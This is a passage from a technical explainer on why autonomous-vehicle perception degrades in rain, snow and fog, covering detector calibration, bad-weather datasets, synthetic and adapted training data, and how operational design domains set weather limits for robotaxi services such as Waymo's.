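Ploughing complicates the matching because it can leave a bank of snow a metre inside the kerb, with a similar long, low shape. If the software matches the bank to the mapped kerb, the car's estimated position shifts sideways by a metre, enough to put a wheel over the centre line. Tall, fixed objects are safer to match because snow changes them less. Even if the car locates itself correctly, the road between the banks may be narrower than the mapped one, with a parking lane buried and a cycle lane full of cleared snow.

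The exact position of the painted lanes is not always enough to determine where to drive on a snowy street. Human drivers tend to follow the tracks of earlier cars, and on a street with two lanes in each direction, those tracks may form a single line straddling both lanes. A robotaxi that keeps to the centre of its mapped lane would then have one wheel in deeper snow and be driving where the people around it don't expect a car.

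## Why learned driving models lose accuracy in unfamiliar weather

A network trained on dry streets may miss a snow-covered parked car even when the camera takes a sharp picture of it. The snow can round off the roof, cover the windows and bury half of each wheel, so the car looks unlike the cars in the training images. A cleaner lens wouldn't help, because the error comes from what the network learned.

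### What a detector learns from clear scenes

An *object detector* is a network that draws a box around each object in an image, labels it (as a car or a pedestrian, say) and gives the box a confidence score between 0 and 1. To train one, engineers collect images in which people have already drawn the correct boxes. Software then repeatedly adjusts the network's millions of internal numbers to reduce its average error,

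$$L = \sum_w q_w L_w$$

where $q_w$ is the share of training images taken in weather $w$, and $L_w$ is the average error on those images. If 0.5% of the images show snow, and errors on them are about as large as on the rest, halving the error in snow lowers the total by only 0.25%. If no images show snow, errors in snow have no effect on training at all.

During training, the network learns whichever features reduce its error, not features chosen by engineers. For cars, these might include the dark strip of shadow under the bumper, the outline of the windows or the sheen of the paint. On a rainy day, the shadow fades under the overcast sky, and the wet road reflects the tail lights, so a second pair appears below the first. Snow soon covers surface texture. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, cite earlier experiments in which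 image networks relied heavily on texture and performed better in changed conditions after training that favoured shape.

Learned driving models lose accuracy in unfamiliar weather because of distribution shift, which means that the conditions they encounter differ from those in their training data. Engineers normally test a detector on images held out from the same collection as its training images. A good score on those images predicts performance in the same mix of weather, but it is weak evidence of how the detector will perform in a different mix.

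### Lost and unfamiliar information

Bad weather causes errors in two ways, and only one of them responds to more training. For a given set of sensors, the error in weather $w$ is

$$E_w = B_w + G_w$$

where $B_w$ is the lowest error that any model could achieve from the same sensor readings, and $G_w$ is the extra error of this particular model. Fog that reduces a pedestrian's contrast below the camera's noise raises $B_w$, and no amount of data will bring it down, though adding a radar might. The snow-covered car mostly raises $G_w$, because a person looking at the same picture would recognise it.

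*RAF* provides a rare side-by-side comparison of when adding a camera helps detection and when it hurts. It adds a camera to L4DR, a published detector that combines lidar with 4D radar. The scores are average precision for cars as seen from above. Adding the camera and retraining the whole system raised the score from 77.0 to 81.5 where the camera had a clear view, but lowered it from 59.0 to 55.6 where weather hid every object from the camera. *RAF*'s own method learns to give less weight to unreliable parts of the image. In the fully hidden scenes it scored 59.0, the same as without the camera, which is about the best possible result when the image contains nothing useful. In partly hidden scenes it scored 82.1, against 78.4 without the camera, so those images still contained information that a better model could use.

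### Why confidence can stay high

A detector's score looks like a probability, but the network computes it from features alone. In a common design, the last step is

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $z$ is a weighted sum of the features that the network has found in that part of the image. Suppose an L-shaped cloud of spray triggers the features for "corner" and "car-sized" strongly enough to make $z$ equal to 4. The score is then 0.98. Nothing in the formula measures whether the training data contained any spray.

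A detector is *calibrated* if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 80% of boxes with a score of 0.8 are correct. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors used outside their training conditions, explains that these detectors often become poorly calibrated. Their scores can be too high or too low, and the error can vary with object size or class. Correcting the scores normally requires labelled examples from the new conditions, which engineers lack.

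The usual measure is *expected calibration error*. It sorts boxes into groups by score and averages the gap between score and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of boxes in group $m$, $N$ is the total number of boxes, $\text{acc}_m$ is the fraction of boxes in the group that are correct, and $\text{conf}_m$ is the group's average score. If 100 boxes score around 0.9 and only 70 are correct, the gap between the group's average score and its accuracy is about 0.2.

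Mahin and colleagues trained five camera detectors on clear daytime scenes and measured their calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, in real rain. The error rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain for the older Faster R-CNN, and from 0.44 to 0.55 for DETR, which uses the transformer architecture. Both were badly calibrated even in clear weather. Three detectors from the YOLO family stayed below 0.03 throughout, which suggests that detectors can avoid high confidence in wrong answers.

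Calibration error covers only the boxes that a detector draws, so it can be low even when the detector misses many objects. A missed object has no low score to alert other software. In the same tests, YOLO11m's scores stayed reliable for the pedestrians it found, but the share of pedestrians it found fell from 55% in clear weather to 42% in rain. The share of its pedestrian boxes that were correct barely changed (75% to 72%). *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) reports a similar pattern from a 2023 experiment in which a detector was applied to an unfamiliar set of driving images. The detector missed 58% of objects, but only 13% of the boxes it kept were wrong.

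Engineers can recover some misses by keeping boxes with lower scores, and Taylor and colleagues measured what that costs. They left the detector unchanged and looked for the highest score threshold $\tau$ that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}(\tau) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le 0.2$$

where $\hat{R}(\tau)$ is the average fraction of objects missed on $n$ labelled calibration images. The small correction for sample size guarantees that the detector will miss at most 20% of objects on average, provided that new images resemble the calibration images. With one threshold for all weather, it missed 25% of objects in fog. Separate thresholds for fog, rain, snow and sand brought misses back under 20% in each, at a cost of 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. On night images from another collection, the same guarantee cost 43 to 117 false alarms per image. A car can discard many false alarms by checking whether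 they persist from frame to frame, but probably not a hundred at a time. It would also have to know which weather it was in, and the team's camera-based weather classifiers could not reliably pick out fog.

### Measuring the loss in real weather

The bad-weather driving datasets that researchers still use most date from around 2020 to 2022. Seeing Through Fog covers about 10,000 km of driving, recorded with cameras, lidar, radar and infrared sensors, and has roughly 100,000 labelled objects. ACDC has 4,006 camera images taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness, each matched with a clear image of the same place to help annotators identify what the weather obscures. Boreas, from the University of Toronto, repeats one route through a year of Canadian weather, mainly to test how well a car can locate itself. K-Radar has roughly 35,000 frames of camera, lidar and 4D radar data from seven conditions,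 ranging from clear skies to heavy snow.

Newer datasets and benchmarks address specific gaps in earlier work. *S2R-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) covers about 700 km of winter driving around Beijing and pairs real snow and fog with artificial versions. Panwar and colleagues simulated 132,996 frames at three calibrated fog densities, partly because ACDC has only about 1,000 foggy images. *ObsDriveBench* (2026) tests how models reason about scenes partly hidden by weather, on the grounds that most earlier work did not go beyond detection.

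The best recent evidence on unfamiliar weather comes from two experiments. Mahin and colleagues trained on 12,424 clear-weather images from the American BDD100K dataset, then tested on 3,563 more and on ACDC's images of fog (490), rain (1,661) and snow (496). In *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained lidar–radar detectors on K-Radar's clear, rain and sleet recordings and tested them on its fog and snow recordings. The results for one of these detectors, L4DR, can be roughly compared with those in *RAF*, where it was trained on all seven conditions. Every score below is an average precision that counts a box as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of their combined area. The first row averages over cars, buses, trucks and people, and the others cover only cars.

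| Detector and training weather | Sensors | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m, clear only (Mahin and colleagues) | Camera | 68 | 69 | 52 | 52 |
| L4DR, all seven conditions (*RAF*) | Lidar, radar | 77 | 90 | 78 | 54 (heavy) |
| L4DR, no fog or snow (Li and colleagues) | Lidar, radar | 68 | 81 | 68 | 32 (heavy) |

L4DR scored 23 points lower in heavy snow than in clear weather when its training included heavy snow, and 37 points lower when it didn't. This suggests that unfamiliarity accounts for about 14 points of the drop. The other 23 points are an upper limit on the effect of losing sensor data to the snow, because they also reflect harder roads and a shortage of snowy training examples. The two results come from different teams whose clear-weather scores differ by 8 points, so their set-ups were not identical and the split is only approximate.

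L4DR scored 13 points higher in fog than in clear weather, whether or not its training data included fog. Fog doesn't improve lidar, so the difference probably arises because K-Radar's foggy recordings come from easier roads. Any harm from unfamiliar fog was too small to show in the scores.

The camera scores have the same problem. BDD100K's clear test images contain about 11 cars each, while ACDC's bad-weather images contain 4 or 5. The bad-weather scenes are less crowded, so the true loss may be larger than the table shows. Buses account for half of the drop in rain. Their score fell from 62 to 30, while the score for cars fell from 83 to 78. ACDC comes from Switzerland, where buses look different from American ones, so some of their drop may be unrelated to rain. The drop for pedestrians, from 64 to 49, matters more and is harder to attribute to the change of country.

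### Where artificial weather misleads

Tests in real fog are hard to schedule, so researchers often use software to add weather to clear images. The standard benchmark, Common Corruptions, applies 15 effects such as blur, noise, snow, frost and fog, each at five strengths. Running it takes hours on a computer instead of a winter of driving, and every image keeps its original labels.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested whether networks' scores under artificial corruptions predict their scores in the real conditions of ACDC. They compared the two for many networks that perform *semantic segmentation*, which labels every pixel as a category such as road, car or sky. The average score over all 15 artificial effects had a correlation of 0.76 with the score in real conditions, where 1 would be a perfect linear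 relationship. Scores under artificial snow had a correlation of 0.87 with scores in real snow, even though the artificial snow looks unconvincing to a person. For fog, the correlation was only 0.35. The frost effect, which overlays a picture of ice crystals, predicted results in real fog much better, at 0.68, and nobody seems to have a firm explanation.

A high correlation means that artificial snow can help an engineer choose the better of two networks, but not predict how well either will perform in real snow. *S2R-Bench* suggests that such predictions can be far off. Wang and colleagues trained a camera detector and a lidar detector only on recordings made in clear weather. The two seemed about equally good in artificial fog, where the camera scored between 23 and 31, depending on the software, and the lidar scored 24. In real fog, the camera scored 8 and the lidar 38. The real and artificial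 recordings come from different roads, which could shift both scores, but both sensors recorded the same scenes each time.

### Collecting and labelling real weather

The most direct remedy is to add labeled recordings of the missing weather to the training set. Engineers search the fleet's recordings for snow or standing water, send a varied selection to annotators, and retrain with those images repeated often enough to affect the average error. They then have to check that clear-weather performance hasn't dropped.

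In *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025) measured the benefit of training on real bad-weather images at Bosch, a large supplier of car parts. They scored segmentation by *mean intersection over union*, which divides the number of pixels that both the network and the annotator assign to a class by the number that either assigns to it, then averages over classes. A network fine-tuned on ACDC's clear images scored 77.0 in snow. Adding real bad-weather images raised that to 82.5, above its score of 78.8 in clear weather. In rain, the score rose from 78.7 to 82.4. Part of the gain may come from the new street scenes in the added images rather than from the weather they show.

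In that test, training on real data removed any visible loss of accuracy in snow. That may not happen everywhere, since L4DR still lost 23 points on K-Radar and heavy snow can remove lidar echoes that labels cannot restore. Data on the rarest conditions is also slow to collect. A fleet can record thousands of frames in one flooded street, but they all show the same water in the same light, so they are much less useful for training than frames from thousands of separate floods. An operator that pauses driverless service during storms has to send out human drivers to record them.

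### Simulated and generated weather

Developers can create bad-weather training data instead of waiting for the weather to occur. The simplest method, *augmentation*, alters existing images by changing their colours, blurring them or overlaying fog. More elaborate methods build a scene in a simulator or use a generative model, a network that produces new images or video.

Shapiro and colleagues combined several of these methods. They replayed simulated drives in different weather, made some images more realistic with a generative model, and used matched pairs of simulated scenes to train a network that turns real clear-weather photographs into bad-weather ones. Training on the converted photographs raised the score in snow from 77.0 to 77.9, about a sixth of the gain from real images. The score rose by 0.3 points in rain and did not improve in fog. Plain augmentation did as well in snow and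 slightly better in rain. The method helped more at night, where it raised the score by 2.7 points, compared with 4.3 for real images.

Lidar results are similar. *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a network that learns to predict how bright lidar echoes should be in rain and snow. Detectors trained on its output did better on real recordings than detectors trained on brightness values from physics formulas. Detectors trained only on real data did best, followed closely by those trained on a mixture of real and simulated data. *WILD SAM* (2026) attributes most of its improvement to augmented frames. Fully synthetic data alone sometimes made detection slightly worse, although in snow it could help as much as augmentation did.

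Generative models may do better as they improve, but they can also introduce labelling errors. If a model changes a dry street into a snowy one and also moves a lane marking or adds a van, the original labels no longer match the scene, and the detector trains on those errors. *RealWeather* (Ning, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem. Its system first turns real bad-weather videos into approximate clear versions, then learns to reverse the change, so its snow and spray come from real examples. A further round of training penalises the system whenever vehicles, pedestrians or lane markings change shape. That round leaves the weather unchanged, because a marking that disappears under snow would otherwise count as an error.

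All generated weather can have this labeling problem. Realistic fog should hide some pedestrians, but the labels copied from the clear image still include them. Training on such labels may teach a detector to predict pedestrians where people usually stand, instead of relying on what is visible in the image.

In February, Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, which simulates driving scenes with matching camera and lidar data. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments. Engineers can change the time of day or weather with a text prompt, or convert ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded. The examples include light snow on the Golden Gate Bridge and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Waymo presents the model as a way to prepare for events its cars have rarely or never encountered, but gives no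 figures for how much it improves their driving. Three months after the announcement, Waymo halted service in five cities because of flooded roads. A simulated flood is useful only if the sensor data represents the water accurately and driving into it has realistic consequences for the simulated car, and Waymo has few real floods against which to check either.

### Domain adaptation

*Domain adaptation* trains a model to work in new conditions using unlabelled recordings from those conditions. One widely copied method, from 2018, trains a second network to classify the detector's internal features as clear or foggy, while adjusting the detector until that classifier fails. If the features no longer differ between clear and foggy scenes, the later stages of the detector should work equally well in both. Taylor and colleagues report in their review that this raised average precision from 18.8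 to 27.6 on Foggy Cityscapes, a set of German street scenes with added fog. A 2023 successor raised it from 23.4 to 42.3, close to the 45.6 of a detector trained with labels for the foggy scenes. These gains are large, but they were measured on artificial fog, and the poor correlation that Agnihotri and colleagues found for fog is a reason to doubt how much of them would carry over to real fog.

Li and colleagues tried a related idea on real weather that was missing from the training data. Their system represents the lidar data as a grid of features seen from above. It adds noise to the grid, then removes the noise in three steps, using the radar data as a guide. Two fixed networks steer the training. One is a detector trained only in clear weather, which must still find the right objects from the repaired features. The other classifies features as clear or not, and it should classify the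 repaired features as clear.

Li and colleagues' repair step improved on L4DR by an average of 3.8 points in conditions missing from training. In a harder test, with training on clear weather and light snow, it raised the score in heavy snow from 30.6 to 37.9. The same system scored 68.4 in clear weather, so a gap of about 30 points remained. Li and colleagues acknowledge that little structure is left to recover in the heaviest snow or fog. The repair also more than doubles processing time, from 30 to 71 milliseconds per frame, although skipping it in clear weather saves some of that time.

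### Reweighting the sensors

*RAF* adjusts the system's reliance on the camera separately for each part of the image. A small network estimates a reliability $r$ between 0 and 1 for each location, and the system multiplies the camera features there by $0.2 + 0.8r$, so features at a location with $r = 0$ keep a fifth of their strength.

The hard part is teaching the network what counts as unreliable. The team labelled whole images as clean or obscured, and trained the camera features to agree with the lidar and radar features only in the clean ones. They then used the degree of agreement at each point as a training label for reliability. When the system instead learned its weights from detection errors alone, its overall score was 76.4, worse than the 78.6 it achieved with the camera and no weighting. This result is a warning for the many fusion systems that learn their weights this way.

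The overall score was 77.5 with lidar and radar alone, 80.2 with the labels, and 82.0 when the method also allowed for small misalignments between the sensors. In heavy snow the full method raised the score from 53.8 to 60.4, still 22 points below the score in clear weather. The method doesn't yet estimate the reliability of lidar or radar, although snow degrades lidar too. It ran at about four frames a second on the researchers' hardware, which is too slow for a car in traffic without further engineering.

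### End-to-end driving models

An *end-to-end* model uses one learned system to turn sensor data into a path or a steering command, as Tesla's largely does. A change in the weather can alter the path such a model produces even when every object is still visible, so object-detection scores measure only some of the ways it can fail.

Researchers often test these models in *open loop*, comparing the path the model chooses with the path a human driver took in a recording, so the model's choice doesn't affect what happens next. In a *closed-loop* test, the model steers a real or simulated car, so its mistakes accumulate. If the car drifts slightly to the left on a wet road, the model gets a view that human drivers rarely had, so its next input is unfamiliar in both weather and position. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) notes that open-loop improvements often fail to make closed-loop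 driving safer. It recommends changing the scene, season, weather, time of day and traffic separately and in combination, because an average can hide a combination in which the model fails.

The effect of weather is hard to isolate because a rainy dataset usually comes from different streets, so a planner may fail because of the rain or because of an unusual junction. *The Constant Eye* (2026) uses an image generator to change a scene's appearance while leaving its layout almost untouched, so the correct path stays the same. Several leading end-to-end models were still fragile under these changes. The proposed remedy is to take visual features from a large general-purpose network and keep that network fixed, so that training on driving data can't narrow what it has learned.

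Tests on real roads are scarcer. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes more than 48 hours of driving over several months, with one model in its original form and one with extra training. Both drove a full route with raindrops or mud on the windscreen, in sun glare and on wet roads. Each condition got three runs, and even three successes out of three are statistically compatible with a true failure rate as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level.

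### Whether scale narrows the gap

Making the network bigger seems to reduce the accuracy lost in bad weather only a little by itself. Mahin and colleagues trained a small and a medium version of the same YOLO detector on the same images. The medium version, which has about eight times as many parameters, scored higher in every condition. But relative to clear weather, the two versions lost almost the same share of their scores in snow (24% and 23%), and the medium version lost only modestly less in rain (25% against 29%).

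Larger and more varied training data looks more promising. Shapiro and colleagues list published scores on ACDC's segmentation test, where adaptation methods from a few years ago, which trained on unlabelled bad-weather images from ACDC, scored between 56 and 73. Two systems built on large networks pretrained on huge collections of general images scored about 78 without using any of ACDC's bad-weather images. In the Bosch team's own tests, one of these networks scored 77.0 in snow and 78.6 in clear weather after fine-tuning on clear scenes alone. For daytime segmentation, at least, most of the weather gap had disappeared before anyone applied a remedy, though night scores were still 21 points behind.

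General image collections contain plenty of snow and fog, so the weather was probably less unfamiliar to these networks than it would seem from the test. Learning from general collections is much harder for lidar and radar, because there is no comparable archive of lidar scans made by ordinary people. Waymo's World Model is partly an attempt to work around that shortage by applying what a model has learned from video to lidar. Waymo's cars had also driven nearly 200 million miles by February 2026, but few of those miles were in the kinds of weather in which the company keeps its cars parked.

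## How an operational design domain is written

A company whose cars drive badly in snow can exclude snow from its operational design domain (ODD). Rain is harder to specify because most companies want to allow some of it, so someone has to decide how much to allow and how to measure it.

### The definition and the standards

Most ODD documents start from J3016, the SAE standard that also defines the levels of automation. Its 2021 edition defines an ODD as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system" or one of its features is "specifically designed to function" (quoted in Met Office and National Physical Laboratory, *Assessing the ODD of AV perception sensors with confidence*, 2024). Its examples include limits on weather, place and time of day, but the list is not exhaustive.

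The definition refers only to what the system is designed for, so a company can put heavy rain in its ODD once it has designed for it, even if the design turns out to be poor. Evidence that the design works belongs in a separate document, the *safety case*, which is the company's structured argument that the system is safe enough.

ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), better known as ISO 34503, is the international standard for writing an ODD. It distinguishes the ODD from the *target operational domain*, the conditions that a service will face where it operates, and from the *current operational domain*, the conditions around the car right now. Let $D$ be the set of conditions in the ODD, and $c$ the current conditions. An ODD exit happens when $c$ leaves $D$. If an operator never accepts a trip outside the ODD, then

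$$A \le P(c \in D)$$

where $A$ is availability by requests and $P(c \in D)$ is the share of requests that arrive in conditions inside the ODD. The ODD therefore sets a ceiling on availability before the operator has made a single decision about a storm.

*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain* (2024) argues that the standards committees have confused the ODD with the world it refers to. In the paper's view, a list of road types and rainfall bands describes an environment, and it becomes an ODD only when a company marks which entries its system can handle. The criticism is fair, and ISO's own explanation is muddled. ISO says in one paragraph that the target domain is often larger than the ODD, but in another it expects the ODD to cover the whole target domain. For weather, the target domain is usually larger, because a city such as Denver gets snow even if a company's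 ODD excludes it.

The ISO standard sorts operating conditions into three classes. *Scenery elements* are fixed things such as roads, junctions and signs. *Environmental conditions* cover weather, airborne particles, light and data connections. *Dynamic elements* are other road users and the car. This structure came from PAS 1883, a British document titled *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020). The British Standards Institution (BSI) withdrew that edition on 25 March 2025 and replaced it with *Operational design domain* (BSI, 2025), a guide to applying the ISO standard, which is still in its first edition.

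The British version puts ice, standing water and flooded roads under scenery, as states of the road surface, and rain under environmental conditions. That makes physical sense, but an engineer who reads only the weather part of an ODD will miss any flood limit.

### How weather becomes a set of limits

The 2020 edition of PAS 1883 shows how standards writers turn weather into something that an engineer can check.

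| Condition | Measure | Bands or categories |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | Millimetres per hour | Light below 2.5, moderate to 7.6, heavy to 50, violent to 100, cloudburst above 100 |
| Snowfall | How far a person can see | Light above 1 km, moderate 0.5–1 km, heavy below 0.5 km |
| Fog | Distance over which a light beam falls to 5% of its strength | None |
| Wind | Metres per second, as an average and as 3-second gusts | Optional Beaufort scale |
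| Road surface | Category | Wet, standing water, flooded, snow, icy, contaminated, mirage |
| Daylight | Lux | Day above 2,000, night below 1 |

The rain bands are optional, but anyone who states a rain limit must also give the time and area over which to average it. The table doesn't give a depth for standing water or a point at which it becomes a flood.

ISO also has rules for combining entries. Permitting a broad category permits everything within it, so an ODD that allows "rainfall" with no further detail includes cloudbursts. Limits can depend on each other, as in one of ISO's examples, where a car may drive at 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. A limit can also include time, such as no more than two minutes of heavy rain. The *OpenODD Concept Paper*, from the industry standards group ASAM, proposes a software-readable format so a simulator could check a scene against the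 ODD automatically.

PAS 1883 includes an ODD from the Capri project, which trialled automated vehicles in London's Olympic Park. The ODD allowed rain up to 10 mm per hour, wind up to 15 metres per second, and light or moderate snowfall. It appears as both a checklist and text, which differ on standing water and snow on the ground. The checklist permits them in "small depths only", without defining "small", while the text permits them with no depth limit. This imprecision is probably tolerable for a slow vehicle in a park, but for a robotaxi the depth of the water can matter more than the rate of the rain.

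### A worked example

A simple ODD for a hypothetical city service allows driving on mapped streets at up to 40 mph, or up to 25 mph when rain exceeds 7.6 mm per hour. The rain rate is a five-minute average over the 1 km weather-radar square that contains the car, and wind speed is a ten-minute average. The table shows how this ODD applies to three situations.

| Attribute | Limit | Evening drizzle | Morning sea fog | After a storm |
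|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain (mm per hour) | At most 25 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Visibility (m) | At least 200 | 3,000 | 80 | 2,000 |
| Wind (metres per second) | At most 15 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| Ice or snow on road | None | None | None | None |
| Standing water on path (cm) | At most 5 | 0 | 0 | Between 3 and 15 |
| **Result** | | Inside | Outside | Unclear |

Conditions fall within the operational design domain only if they meet every limit at once. A drizzle that meets the limits on rain, wind and visibility is inside the domain, but a fog that breaks the visibility limit is outside it, even with no rain or wind.

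After the storm, the rain has almost stopped and every measurement of the air is well within its limit, but water covers the road under a railway bridge. The ODD specifies whether the car may drive through water 3 cm or 15 cm deep, but the car can't tell which depth this is, so nobody knows whether the road is inside the ODD.

ISO requires a company to define attributes so that the system can detect whether it is still within them. A depth limit fails that requirement if the car cannot measure depth. The company could treat an unknown depth as outside the ODD, or replace the limit with something the car can observe, such as "no water covering the full width of the lane". Either rule would keep the car out of the underpass, but would also make it stop for a harmless film of water that spanned the lane. In a city with poor drains, this could cancel many trips on a wet day.

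### Why the limits are hard to set

Rain rate is a convenient measure because weather services already report it, but it leaves out the size of the drops. The rate is

$$r = \frac{\pi}{6}\int N(D)\,D^3\,v(D)\,dD$$

where $N(D)$ is the number of drops of diameter $D$ in each cubic metre of air, and $v(D)$ is how fast they fall. The loss of light depends on how much area the drops block, so it follows $\int N(D)\,D^2\,dD$ instead. Drops 2 mm across fall at about 6.5 metres per second, and 1 mm drops at about 4. To produce the same rain rate, the air must hold about 13 of the small drops for every large one, and those 13 block about three times as much light. Two showers of 10 mm per hour can therefore affect a camera or lidar quite differently.

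Radar has the same problem, although its losses are calculated with a different formula. The Met Office and National Physical Laboratory calculated radar losses from drop sizes measured across Britain and found that they varied very widely at any given rain rate. The ITU formula used earlier gives a single loss for each rate, so it can only be right on average.

PAS 1883 has no entry for spray from other vehicles, although its list of airborne particles includes sea spray, dust, smoke and volcanic ash. A company can add its own entry, but it would then need a way to measure spray, which depends on traffic speed, the depth of water on the road and the vehicle in front.

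An operational design domain can also set limits on the effects of weather, such as visibility, instead of its physical properties, such as drop size. Connected Places Catapult's *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2021) compares the two. Physical properties relate more directly to sensors, whereas effects are easier to understand and more likely to appear in weather records. But a visibility limit that suits a camera in fog can be too strict for radar.

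An ODD also has to account for combinations of conditions. At 40 mph, a car that can detect obstacles 40 m away can stop in time on dry asphalt but not on a wet road, where it needs about 50 m. Conditional limits can handle a pair of conditions like this, but an ODD with six weather attributes of four bands each has 4,096 combinations, and no company can test them all on the road.

Weather varies from street to street, too. If a quarter of a radar square gets 40 mm of rain per hour and the rest is dry, the average is 10 mm per hour, so every car in the square is inside the example ODD, including those in the downpour. Khastgir warns that the rain falling on a particular vehicle may be much heavier than the stated value. The new edition of PAS 1883 has detailed examples of how to describe wind and rain over time and area. These should make limits easier to compare, but they can't increase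 the resolution of the measurements.

Similar weather can affect lidar in different ways. At the British test site described earlier, a lidar measured three identical targets 16, 53 and 69 m away on the same day. The weather was practically the same, but the echoes variously increased, decreased or did not change. The Met Office and National Physical Laboratory suspect that small details of viewing angle and condensation matter a great deal.

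They conclude that engineers should treat the limit itself as uncertain, and not only the measurement. Suppose the best estimate of the highest safe rain rate is 25 mm per hour, with a standard error of 6, and a car measures 15 mm per hour, with a standard error of 4. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the chance that the rain is actually beyond the safe limit is

$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{25 - 15}{\sqrt{4^2 + 6^2}}\right) \approx 8\%$$

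where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An engineer who treated 25 as exact would get 0.6%. Halving the error of the rain sensor brings the 8% down only to about 6%, so the company would do better to spend its money on finding out where the limit is.

Flooding is the worst case, because the same rain can produce a dry road or a deep pool. If one hectare of paving drains into an underpass, rain of 25 mm per hour delivers 250 cubic metres of water an hour. A drain that carries 280 cubic metres an hour keeps the road clear. If leaves halve its capacity, 110 cubic metres remain after an hour. Spread over 300 square metres, that water is about 37 cm deep, which is nearly enough to float the two-tonne car in the earlier example. No rain limit can separate these two cases, because they differ only in how much water the drain can carry.

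### Conditions that nobody lists

Koopman and Fratrik (2019) argue in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events* that typical ODDs also leave out many conditions. They point to a 2017 NHTSA document that lists road types, geography, speed, weather and "other domain constraints". In their experience of autonomous vehicle projects, the "other" category is very long and hard to fill in without having built such vehicles. Their own list includes glare, electromagnetic interference, social customs among drivers and temporary traffic rules during a hurricane evacuation.

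Koopman and Fratrik also argue that a company must check the ODD together with three other things: the objects and events a car encounters, the manoeuvres it makes, and the faults it develops. For every combination of the four, the company must either show that the car can handle it or declare it outside the car's operating limits. A company with a large fleet can't dismiss a combination just because it is unlikely. Something that happens once in 10 million miles would have happened about 20 times in Waymo's first 200 million.

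The paper treats floods, water-filled potholes and washed-out bridges as temporary obstacles, not as part of the ODD. It notes that some vehicle has to be the first to find such an obstacle, even if a shared map then alerts all the others.

ISO accepts that no practical operational design domain will cover everything a car may meet. It therefore calls for an objective boundary and for a car that can fall back to a safe state when it crosses that boundary. Companies can also add attributes to the domain as they learn.

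This fallback works well for conditions the company has listed, such as fog that thickens during a trip. It works much less well for unlisted conditions, because the car has no limit to compare them with. It may still help if the car detects that its sensors or predictions are performing badly, even if it can't identify the cause. But in unfamiliar weather an object detector can also give wrong results with high confidence, and the car may then not detect the problem.

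Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, point out that these descriptions depend on people's understanding of how conditions vary, and that engineers use them to shape both data collection and testing. An omission can therefore affect both. If nobody lists wet leaves on the road, nobody collects images of them or tests for them, and the test results still look complete. Koopman and Fratrik seem right that ODDs are incomplete, and they say the same of their own list. *Navigating the landscape of operational design domains* (2025), a survey of the field, finds many open challenges and few established methods.

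### What companies publish

California's public filings allow a comparison over time. In February 2022, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid passenger services, let Waymo and Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, charge for rides with a safety driver on board. Neither could operate in heavy fog or heavy rain. Cruise received the state's first permit for paid driverless rides that June. CPUC's *Resolution TL-19137* (2022) limited it to 30 cars on certain San Francisco streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at no more than 30 mph. The permit excluded heavy rain, heavy fog, heavy smoke, hail, sleet and snow. (Cruise lost its California permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors later closed the service.)

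In a statement dated 14 August 2026, Waymo (2026) gives a far wider ODD for California. It covers every type of road a ride service would use, at all speed limits. For weather, it includes "all rain, fog, and other conditions" and excludes driverless operation only when snow or ice has built up over a wide area.

| | Cruise, June 2022 | Waymo, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Selected San Francisco streets | All types, including freeways |
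| Speed | Up to 30 mph | All speed limits |
| Rain and fog | Not if heavy | All |
| Snow and ice | No snow | Not if widespread |

The change probably reflects real progress but exaggerates it. Waymo's ODD includes all rain, yet the company still paused Bay Area service for the storm of 23 November. In April it had also restricted its cars at times and places with a higher risk of flooded high-speed roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), but the August weather entry omits that restriction. The published ODD is the outer limit of what Waymo may do in California. Whether a car comes on a wet night depends on the company's internal limits, and the rain rates, visibility and water depths that trigger them are also internal. Because the published ODD applies only to California, it doesn't establish how much snow Waymo will accept in Denver.

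Its rivals have published less about their weather limits. Zoox announced in March 2024 that its robotaxis would start driving in light rain and at night, at up to 45 mph. When Tesla opened its Austin service in 2025, it told riders that bad weather could limit or stop the service. Neither description includes a numerical weather limit that an outsider could check against weather records.

Companies have some good reasons to keep the details private. The limits change with the software, and a competitor could learn from them. A published limit could also become evidence in a lawsuit if, for example, a car drove in rain of 26 mm per hour when the limit was 25. But a city official planning for a storm would find a rain rate more useful than the word "all", and the current filings don't provide one.

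### Who approves the limits

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they may carry paying passengers. The DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes them as the country's most comprehensive.

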